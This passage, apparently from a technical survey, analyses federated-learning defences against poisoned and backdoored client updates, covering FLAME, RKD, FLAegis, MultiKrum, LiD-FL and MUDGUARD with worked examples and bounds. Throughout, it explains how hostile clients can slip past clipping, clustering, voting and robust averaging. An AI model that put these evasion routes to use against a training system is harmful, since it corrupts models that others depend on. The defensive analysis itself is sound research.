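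Clipping limits an update's length but leaves its direction unchanged. Suppose the selected cluster contains 12 benign updates, all equal to (1, 0), and 3 poisoned updates that point along the second axis, so the contamination φ is 0.2.

| Each poisoned update | Length limit | Average of the 15 updates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | None | (0.8, 2.0) |
| (0, 10) | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) |
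| (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.1) |

If the server clips updates to a maximum length of 1, an attacker gains nothing by sending an update of length 10, but clipping doesn't weaken a poisoned update of length 1. Lowering the limit to 0.5 slows honest learning and the attack equally. A backdoor can therefore still build up over many rounds.

Clipping caps the error in any one round. Two updates of length at most S are at most 2S apart, so by the bias formula the average lies within 2φS of the mean of the clipped benign updates, or 0.4S when φ = 0.2.

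### Noise and the limits of its proof

After averaging, FLAME adds a random number to every weight. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\sigma=\lambda S_t,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{p}}$$

The formula comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a change in the training data can affect the distribution of an algorithm's output. A smaller ε makes the limit stricter, and p is a small allowance for failure. Nguyen and colleagues reason that if poisoned examples barely affect the output, the model can't have learned a backdoor from them.

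To choose the noise level, the server needs the model's sensitivity, meaning how far a change in the training data can move the model. The server can't measure this without the data, so Nguyen and colleagues assume that sensitivity grows with the length of the update and use S_t in its place.

They prove that a large change in the length or angle of a model's weight vector means high sensitivity, but only for linear models. A linear model's output is w · x = ‖w‖‖x‖cos θ, so changing the length or angle of w changes the output directly. For neural networks they rely on experiments and say that proving the claim is an open problem even when all the data are in one place.

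The experiments also used ε values of 395 for device traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for text, which are too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Differential privacy allows an outcome to be up to e^ε times as likely with the poisoned data as without it, apart from the allowance p, so even at ε = 395 the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

With these settings, λ was 0.01 for device traffic and 0.001 for images and text. The CIFAR-10 network had about 2.7 million weights, so the noise vector was about 1.6 times as long as the longest permitted update. But its standard deviation along any single direction was only 0.001S_t. With φ = 0.2, poisoned updates can push the average by 0.2S_t in the same direction every round, which is 200 times that standard deviation, so the noise can't hide a steady push. If the noise stops a backdoor, it is probably because small changes to all the weights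 disrupt the model's response to the trigger.

### Testing the parts of FLAME

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much noise FLAME needs with and without its other steps. They used device traffic and 100 clients, 40 of them hostile. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

| Noise σ | Noise only | Clustering and noise | Clustering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 80.5% | 0%, 100% |
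| 0.08 | 3.5%, 66.7% | 0%, 66.7% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.10 | 0%, 54.2% | 0%, 66.1% | 0%, 87.6% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at σ = 0.10, where clean accuracy was 54.2%. With clustering, the lowest noise level was enough to remove it. Adding clipping improved clean accuracy but could not lower the attack success rate, which was already zero. The test always included some noise, so it doesn't show whether the server still needed noise after clustering.

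A test of FLAME gives better evidence for clipping and noise. Its clustering kept mostly poisoned updates and, on its own, failed to stop the backdoor. With clipping and noise added, the backdoor never worked, and accuracy on clean data rose from 92% to 100%. But the hostile clients had weakened their attack to look benign, and a stronger attack with the same share of poisoned updates might succeed.

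A simpler combination of k-means, a fixed length limit and fixed noise did much worse than FLAME on CIFAR-10. The backdoor succeeded 51.9% of the time and clean accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME. Against a backdoor that targets unusual inputs, FLAME reduced the attack success rate from 42.8% to 4.0%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 84.3% to 79.3%.

### Robust averages inside the cluster

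The server can also replace the plain average of the selected updates with a median, a trimmed mean or MultiKrum.

Suppose the 12 benign updates are evenly spaced from 0.45 to 1.55 in one entry, so their mean is 1. The three poisoned updates share a value, either far outside this range or inside it. The table gives the results when the server assumes that three updates are poisoned, so the trimmed mean discards the three lowest and three highest values and MultiKrum averages 12 updates.

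| Poisoned value | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

When the poisoned value is −5, every robust method does better than the plain average, and MultiKrum removes all three poisoned updates. When it is 0.5, the plain average comes closest to 1. MultiKrum does worst because it keeps the poisoned updates and discards the three largest benign ones.

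If the server assumes only one poisoned update, the trimmed mean keeps two of the three values at −5 and falls to 0.03. The median avoids this problem, but it can lose much of what unusual benign clients contribute. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a median over all clients, without clustering, blocked the backdoor on all three datasets, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.1%, compared with 91.9% for FLAME.

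### MultiKrum's guarantee

For n updates, f of them poisoned, MultiKrum scores each update by its mean squared distance to its n − f nearest updates, counting itself. It then averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues proved that its robustness coefficient, which compares the squared error with the variance of the benign updates, is at most

$$\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(1+\sqrt2)^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac fm\right)^2\right\}$$

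The guarantee requires n > 2f and m ≤ n − f, where m is the number of updates the server averages. When the server applies MultiKrum inside a cluster, n is the size of the cluster and f the number of poisoned updates in it. For 15 updates, three of them poisoned, the upper bound on the coefficient is 7.8 if the server averages up to seven updates and 4.4 if it averages 12. Bareilles and colleagues also prove that the coefficient is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when m = n − f and n > 3f, so it lies between 1.3 and 4.4 when the server averages 12.

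Clustering can halve the guaranteed limit on the error. Without it, the server has 20 updates, eight of them poisoned, and the bound is 17.3. The square root of that bound limits the error to 4.2 times the typical distance between a benign update and the benign mean. With clustering, the limit falls to 2.1 times that distance. This comparison assumes that the benign updates are equally spread out in both cases, and it ignores any that the clustering has discarded.

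The guarantee still permits harmful errors. In the example with poisoned values of 0.5, MultiKrum's error of 0.24 is about 0.7 times the typical benign distance, which is well within the limit. As with clipping, such errors can add up if the attackers push in the same direction every round.

### The server does not know φ

Once the server has selected a cluster, the robust average depends on φ, the hostile fraction inside that cluster, instead of the hostile fraction among all clients. If eight of 20 clients are hostile, clustering may reduce φ below 40%, but it may also raise φ above one half. In that case no robust average has a guarantee, although a robust average of all 20 updates would have had one.

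Even a server that knows exactly how many clients are hostile doesn't know φ. If f of n clients are hostile and the server keeps c updates, the number of poisoned updates in the cluster can be anything from

$$\max\{0,\ f-(n-c)\}\quad\text{to}\quad\min\{f,\ c\}$$

With eight hostile clients out of 20, a cluster of 15 may contain three to eight poisoned updates, so φ is between 0.20 and 0.53. For a cluster of 12, φ is between 0 and 0.67.

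The server can assume a cautiously high number of poisoned updates, but this weakens the guarantee. For a cluster of 15 updates, MultiKrum allows it to assume at most seven, which gives a bound of 46.6. That is worse than the bound of 17.3 for MultiKrum on all 20 updates with eight known to be poisoned. A cautious server could therefore get a better guarantee by not clustering.

### RKD: a median model and distillation

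RKD, the 2025 backdoor defence by Alharbi and colleagues, runs HDBSCAN on the models' similarity to the previous global model. After selecting a cluster, the server takes three more steps:

1. It takes the median of each weight across the selected models to form a median model.
2. It measures each model's distance from the median model by adding up the absolute differences between their weights. It keeps the models whose distance is below a threshold.
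3. It averages these models to form a new one, which it then trains further by knowledge distillation. The kept models classify the server's unlabelled data, and the new model learns to reproduce the average of their outputs.

The threshold matters if several poisoned models remain. Alharbi and colleagues suggest μ + kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances and k is a setting. Distant models raise both μ and σ, which makes them harder to exclude. If a fraction φ of the models all lie at the same large distance, they can be at most

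$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. For φ = 0.2 this is 2, so a server that uses k = 2 keeps the poisoned models however far away they are. With k = 1, it can exclude them.

In their experiments with 30 clients, Alharbi and colleagues also tested RKD with parts removed. Without the clustering and median steps, distillation gave reasonable protection when 20% of clients were hostile, but protection dropped sharply at 40%. With clustering but no median step, the defence worked at 20% and was noticeably weaker at 40%. The tests at 60% used a different backdoor attack, so they don't isolate the effect of having more hostile clients.

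Distillation mainly improves accuracy. Without it, accuracy was about 20% lower, but the attack success rate stayed low. The improvement depends on a large server dataset, equal to 16% of all the training data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, this would be 8,000 images, almost six times as many as the average client held. The images don't need labels, but they must be suitable.

### FLAegis: a split followed by a peak

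*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) also combines clustering with a robust average. The server first replaces the numbers in each update with letters that each stand for a range of values. This ignores small variations within a range and is meant to make larger differences clearer. It then compares the resulting sequences by cosine similarity and applies spectral clustering, without fixing the number of clusters in advance.

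If the server finds a single cluster, it assumes that nobody is attacking. If it finds more, it splits the clients again into two groups and flags the smaller one as potentially malicious. Checking for a single cluster first avoids splitting the clients when all their updates look alike. But benign clients with very different data may also form several clusters, and the server would then discard the smaller group. The rule also requires most clients to be honest.

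To limit the damage from poisoned updates that remain, FLAegis uses a fast Fourier transform to estimate how the clients' values for each weight are distributed, then takes the value where the distribution peaks. The server doesn't need to know φ for this, but identical poisoned values can create a peak. In the earlier example, the three values at −5 would form the highest peak if the server smoothed the distribution with a normal curve whose standard deviation was below about 0.12. With more smoothing, the highest peak would be among the 12 benign values.

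Mármol Campos and colleagues tested FLAegis on non-IID data against several attacks, including label flipping and LIE. They report better detection and higher accuracy than other defences.

### When excluding updates costs more than it saves

A server that discards suspicious updates may lose more accuracy by excluding benign updates than it gains by excluding hostile ones. Suppose the updates from 12 benign clients form two groups, one of seven and one of five, whose means are a distance D apart. Eight hostile clients send updates whose mean is a distance A from the benign mean. If the server keeps only the group of seven, its average is 5D/12, or about 0.42D, from the benign mean. If it averages all 20 updates, the error is 0.4A. Keeping only the group of seven is therefore worse unless A is greater than about 1.04D.

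Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, analyse this trade-off for training with a server. Hostile clients have wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol. Let δ be the hostile fraction, ξ the largest distance of a benign client's gradient from the benign mean, and A the largest distance of a poisoned gradient from that mean. After long training, the remaining error, measured by the squared gradient of the benign clients' average loss, is at most proportional to

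$$\text{plain mean: }\delta^2A^2,\qquad \text{robust average: }\rho^2\xi^2$$

where ρ depends on the robust method and can't be smaller than the lesser of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. The proportionality constant is the same for both. If A = ξ and δ = 0.2, the plain mean's term is 0.04ξ², compared with at least 0.11ξ² for a robust average. For δ = 0.4, the terms are 0.16ξ² and at least ξ². These are bounds on the error, so they don't show that the plain mean always does better.

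Wrong labels can only change a gradient by a limited amount, because relabelling an example changes the error at each output neuron by at most 1. Peng and colleagues use this kind of limit to bound A for softmax regression, a classifier without hidden layers. They show that A and ξ are of similar size when each benign client holds a single class that no other client has and the inputs have similar lengths.

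The experiments used ten clients, one of them hostile, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When each client held one class, the plain mean was more accurate than the other methods, including the trimmed mean and LFighter, which combines cluster size with density and is a later version of Jebreel and colleagues' label-flipping defence. All the methods were less accurate than training without an attack, partly because the hostile client was the only one with its class. The plain mean lost its advantage when the clients' data differed less. For softmax regression on MNIST, it was clearly the worst method on IID data, and LFighter was among the best when clients held moderately different mixtures of classes.

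In January 2026, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extended the analysis to peer-to-peer learning, where clients average their neighbours' models without a server. When benign clients' data differ greatly, a weighted mean can do better than robust averages in any of these situations:

- The hostile fraction of the whole network is lower than the highest hostile fraction around any benign client.
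- The network falls apart into separate pieces if the hostile clients are removed.
- Benign clients have few links to one another, and some have many hostile neighbours.

In one test, a single hostile client made up 10% of the network but a third of some benign clients' neighbourhoods. The weighted mean was the most accurate method in that test when each client held different classes, but not when the data were IID.

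These three situations don't arise in ordinary federated learning. The server receives updates from all participating clients, so the local and network-wide fractions of hostile clients are the same, and benign clients can't lose contact with one another. The case for the plain mean then depends on the data being very uneven and A being limited.

A client that can send any update can make A arbitrarily large. With δ = 0.1 and A = ξ, the plain mean's error term is 0.01ξ². If a hostile client raises A to 100ξ, the term becomes 100ξ². Clipping would limit A without excluding any client, although it would also shorten some benign updates.

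Even with limited A, the result doesn't rule out backdoors, because it measures error only on the benign clients' data.

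## Returning several models instead of choosing one

Clipping, noise and robust averages still produce a single model, so selecting the wrong cluster harms everyone who uses it. The server can instead train several models and let users choose between them. For example, if ten updates are near +1 and ten are near −1, the server can return one model per group, and one of them will be good whichever group is benign.

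### How long the list must be

List-decodable learning formalizes this idea. The learner outputs a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be acceptable, but it does not identify which one. It must be given a lower bound γ on the fraction of the data that is benign.

Suppose the server knows that at least 4 of 20 clients are benign, so γ = 0.2, and the updates form five tight groups of four. Any of the five could be the benign group, so the server must return a model for each to be sure of including the benign group's model. Five models are enough because 20 clients can't form more than five separate groups of four. In general, the number of separate groups large enough to contain all the benign clients is at most 1/γ, rounded down.

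When γ is above one half, most clients are benign and the list has a single entry. If the server knows only that at least one client is benign, it may need as many models as there are clients. Overlapping groups can also lengthen the list. The general definition allows any length that is polynomial in 1/γ.

### LiD-FL: a list that the clients vote on

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, apply this idea to federated learning. Their server neither clusters the updates nor averages them. It keeps q models and repeats four steps:

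1. It picks one of the q models at random and sends it to one randomly chosen client.
2. The client trains the model and returns an update. The server adds the resulting model to the list, which now has q + 1 candidates.
3. The server sends all the candidates to all the clients. Each honest client votes for the one with the lowest loss on its own validation data, and hostile clients vote as they like.
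4. The server deletes the candidate with the fewest votes.

The candidate with the fewest votes has at most 1/(q + 1) of them. If q is at least ⌊1/γ⌋, this share is less than γ, so a model that all the honest clients vote for always survives. If they split their votes between two models, at least one survives, because the server deletes only one candidate per round.

The guarantee fails if the server overestimates γ. Suppose the server sets q = 2 because it believes 8 of 20 clients are honest, but only 6 are. The 14 hostile clients can give 7 votes to each of two bad models, and the server then deletes the good model, which has only 6 votes.

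### The convergence theorem

Let f be the honest clients' average loss, w* the model that minimises it and w_T the best model on the list after T rounds. Leaving out factors close to one, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[f(w_T)-f(w^*)]\le e^{-\frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta q}T}\,\mathbb{E}[f(w_0)-f(w^*)]+\frac{q\,(4\eta\beta+\sigma^2)}{2\alpha\gamma}$$

The proof assumes that the clients' data are IID and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, with a curvature between α and β. The curvature assumption rules out ordinary neural networks. The proof also assumes that the random error in an honest gradient has variance at most σ², and that each honest client can measure a model's loss to within η with probability at least p.

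A round can improve the best model only if the server picks that model and sends it to an honest client, which happens with probability of at least γ/q. Both this probability and the error that remains after long training get worse quickly as γ falls:

| Honest share γ | List length q | Minimum chance of a useful round, γ/q | Factor in the remaining error, q/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 60% | 1.7 |
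| 0.4 | 2 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4% | 25 |

The theorem also needs enough clients for honest votes to outweigh honest mistakes. If δ is the permitted chance of a failed vote in one round, the stated minimum is

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\left(\gamma p^{q+1}-\frac{1}{q+1}\right)}$$

For γ = 0.4, q = 2, p = 0.99 and a 99% chance that no vote fails in 1,500 rounds, this gives a minimum of 109 clients. The proof omits a square when it bounds the chance of a failed vote. Restoring the square raises the minimum to about 800, or about 190 with a sharper inequality. The experiments used 35 clients, fewer than any of these figures.

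### LiD-FL against hostile majorities

Liu and colleagues tested six attacks on IID data, including label flipping, sign flipping and LIE. The hostile clients also voted for the worst model on the list. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the six attacks. The last column shows the best result among plain averaging, the median of each entry, the geometric median and averaging with a length limit.

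| Data and model | Hostile share | LiD-FL | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, logistic regression | 40% | 57% | 24% |
| FEMNIST, logistic regression | 60% | 55% | 2% |
| FEMNIST, logistic regression | 80% | 49% | 1% |
| FEMNIST, neural network | 60% | 71% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 60% | 50% | 9% |

When 60% of clients were hostile and sent random noise, LiD-FL lost its lead. It came last on CIFAR-10, with 51% accuracy against 57% to 63% for the others, and last with logistic regression on FEMNIST. With the neural network on FEMNIST it came second, at 71%, behind averaging with a length limit at 78%. Random noise partly cancels in an average, but LiD-FL uses only one client's update per round.

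The table omits the neural network's results on FEMNIST with 80% of clients hostile, because they look unreliable. For three of the other methods, the reported figures and their standard deviations match those at 60% for every attack. Four of LiD-FL's six figures also match, so a copying error seems likely.

In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues combined the list with a form of clustering. The server picks an update at random, groups it with its nearest neighbours so that the group is as large as the number of honest clients, averages the group, and sets it aside. It repeats this until no updates are left, then uses one of the averages, chosen at random. With 60% of clients hostile, the lowest accuracy of the FEMNIST neural network rose from 71% to 74%. Choosing a group at random is less risky here than in an ordinary defence because the vote can still remove the resulting model.

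All these scores are for the best model on the final list, which Liu and colleagues identified using the clients' test data. A real client would have to find that model itself. On FEMNIST, the average client had about 207 validation images. With that many, a client could measure an accuracy of 72% with a typical error of 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a working model from a broken one.

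Returning several models doesn't help against a backdoor, which none of the six attacks planted. A backdoored model can have the lowest loss on clean data, so honest clients may vote for it. Over many rounds, backdoored models could replace every clean one on the list.

### MUDGUARD: each cluster gets its own average

MUDGUARD (Wang et al., final version December 2024) still clusters the client updates but doesn't select one cluster. The server averages the updates within each cluster and sends the result only to the clients in that cluster. If the clustering is correct, hostile clients poison only their own model, even when they are the majority.

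To form the clusters, the server subtracts from each update the mean of that update's entries, then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates. This is called the adjusted cosine similarity. Each client then has a row of n similarities, one for each client including itself. The server runs DBSCAN on the Euclidean distances between these rows, with a radius of 1 in the experiments.

Comparing rows of the similarity matrix widens the gap between groups. Suppose 8 benign and 12 hostile updates each have a similarity of 0.4 to the others in their group and 0 to the other group. Two rows from the same group differ in two places and are a Euclidean distance of 0.85 apart, while a benign row and a hostile row differ in every place and are 2.2 apart. A radius of 1 therefore separates the groups.

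The adjusted similarity ignores the length of updates, as the ordinary one does, because the mean grows in proportion to the update. Wang and colleagues are wrong to say that it reflects length as well as direction. Length plays no role in their full system anyway, since clients send only the sign of each gradient entry. To keep any single server from seeing an update, clients split these signs into encrypted shares for several servers, most of which must be honest.

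In the main tests, 100 clients held non-IID MNIST data. The table compares the honest clients' model with one trained by the same number of honest clients alone. The Trim attack is untargeted and designed against the trimmed mean. In the edge-case attack, hostile clients train on sevens that come from old Swedish church records and are labelled as ones.

| Hostile share | Accuracy, honest clients alone | Accuracy, Trim attack | Backdoor success | Edge-case success |
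|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| 70% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 96.9% | 93.7% | 0.2% | 9.3% |

The abstract reports attack success rates of about 0% to 5%, but the edge-case attack exceeded that range when 70% or more of the clients were hostile. This attack's poisoned examples closely resemble real ones, so its updates are harder to separate.

Wang and colleagues also designed a backdoor attack against MUDGUARD in which each hostile client balances the strength of its backdoor against the similarity between its poisoned update and the honest update it would have sent. On MNIST, the backdoor's success rate in the honest cluster stayed near zero, because updates similar enough to join that cluster carried too weak a backdoor, and updates with stronger backdoors were placed in the hostile cluster. Wang and colleagues do not explore attacks in which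 hostile clients behave honestly in some rounds. Such clients would receive the honest cluster's model and could poison it later with an update similar enough to be placed in that cluster.

Protecting the updates from the servers adds considerable time and traffic. With CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, one round took 48 seconds and 5,909 MB of traffic, compared with 24 seconds and 758 MB for ordinary federated learning. Sending only signs helps reduce both, since an earlier version took 95 seconds and 16,331 MB, but it also makes the clustering less accurate.

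### When clustering errors persist

MUDGUARD sometimes puts honest and hostile clients in the same cluster, mostly early in training, when their updates still look alike. Wang and colleagues argue that these errors correct themselves as the two groups' updates move apart.

*Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that a similar scheme can fail to recover from a wrong grouping, even without hostile clients. In its example, clients 1 and 2 share the same best model, at 0, and client 3's best model is at 2. All three start at 1.5. The server groups them correctly in the first round, which moves clients 1 and 2 to 1 and client 3 to 2. Client 2's loss is flat at 1, so its gradient there is zero. Client 3's gradient is also zero, because it has reached its best model, so the server groups clients 2 and 3 together. Their average gradient is zero,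 so client 2 stays at 1 while client 1 continues to 0.

This is a constructed case, and MUDGUARD's good final accuracy suggests that such failures were rare in its tests. Still, it shows a risk of giving clients different models. Their next updates start from different points, so a difference between two updates may reflect an earlier clustering error instead of the clients' data.

### Averaging only with similar clients

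Werner and colleagues avoid this by comparing all gradients at the same point. Each client sends its own model to all the others, which compute their gradients on it and send them back. The client then estimates the centre of its group, starting from its own gradient. At each step, it keeps every gradient within distance τ of the current centre v, replaces every other gradient with v, and takes the average as the new centre.

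Suppose a client's gradient is 0.8, the eight honest clients in its group average 1, and 12 hostile clients send −1. With τ = 1, the client replaces the hostile values with 0.8, so the new centre is (8 × 1 + 12 × 0.8)/20 = 0.88. The next centre is 0.93, and later ones keep moving towards 1.

Hostile clients have more influence if they stay just inside the radius. If the eight honest gradients all equal 1 and two hostile clients send 1.9, the centre settles at 1.18, or at 1.54 with 12 hostile clients. The client has avoided choosing between clusters, but hostile updates within its own group can still shift the centre.

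For a client i whose group has n_i of the N clients, Werner and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the centre by a constant times

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma^3}{\Delta}+\beta_i\sigma\Delta$$

Here σ² bounds the variance of the gradients within a group, Δ is the minimum distance between the means of different groups, and β_i is the hostile share of all clients. The term σ²/n_i would remain even if the client's group were known exactly. The term σ³/Δ comes from having to find the group, and β_iσΔ comes from the damage done by hostile clients. This damage grows with Δ because the method uses a wider radius when groups are further apart, which gives attackers more room.

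The guarantee requires IID data within each group and a distance Δ that is large compared with σN/n_i. It also requires β_i to be below a small constant times the group's share of clients, n_i/N, so it doesn't cover hostile majorities. For training, Werner and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, assuming that training batches are large enough and that members of each group share the same best model.

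The method reached 75.4% accuracy on MNIST with 300 clients in four groups, each with images rotated by a different angle. Accuracy was 71.3% when each client trained alone, 46.6% with one shared model and 84.7% when the clients' groups were known in advance. The method's gain over training alone was about a third of the gain from knowing the groups.

Each client also receives the others' models and gradients, which weakens privacy, and the number of messages grows with the square of the number of clients. With 100 clients, each round involves 9,900 model transfers and 9,900 gradient transfers. Another version needs less communication because a server groups clients by running averages of their gradients, but its guarantee requires stronger assumptions about how similar the clients in a group are.

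### Small groups are easier to dominate

Six hostile clients are only 6% of 100, but if they join four honest clients with unusual data, they are a majority of that group. If the server averaged all 100 updates, the error would be 0.06 times the distance between the hostile and honest means. If it averages only the group's updates, the error is 0.6 times that distance. The server can't rely on a median or trimmed mean within the group either, because most of the members are hostile.

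The attackers can choose which group to target because clients are grouped by the updates they send. If the four honest clients are the only speakers of some language, six attackers who imitate their updates could take over that language's model without harming the others.

Small groups also learn from less data, which can lower accuracy even when the clustering is perfect. In MUDGUARD's tests on CIFAR-10, a model trained only by honest clients lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy when the number of clients fell from 50 to 10.

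Non-IID data cause a related problem for LiD-FL, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work to extend to such data. If eight of the 20 clients are honest but split into two groups of four that prefer different models, each group controls only 20% of the votes. The server would then need a list of five models instead of two to guarantee both groups a suitable one.

### Who can use several models

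If an application needs one public model, someone must still pick it from the list. Averaging the models or combining their answers by vote is unsafe, because with 80% of clients hostile, four of the five models may be poisoned. A server with clean data could test the models, but it could also have used those data to choose between clusters during training. If it waits until the end, it compares only a few finished models once, so it can test them more thoroughly than it could in each of 500 rounds.

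Returning several models is easiest to accept when the users also take part in training, have data of their own, and don't all need the same model. A phone can compare next-word predictors on what its owner has typed, and a hospital can test diagnostic models on its own patients' data, though these tests can still miss a backdoor.

A maker of cars that recognise traffic signs can't leave the choice of model to drivers, who have no labelled images to test with. New customers of a spam filter have a similar problem if they have no labelled messages. MUDGUARD would have no model for these customers until they had sent an update and joined a cluster.
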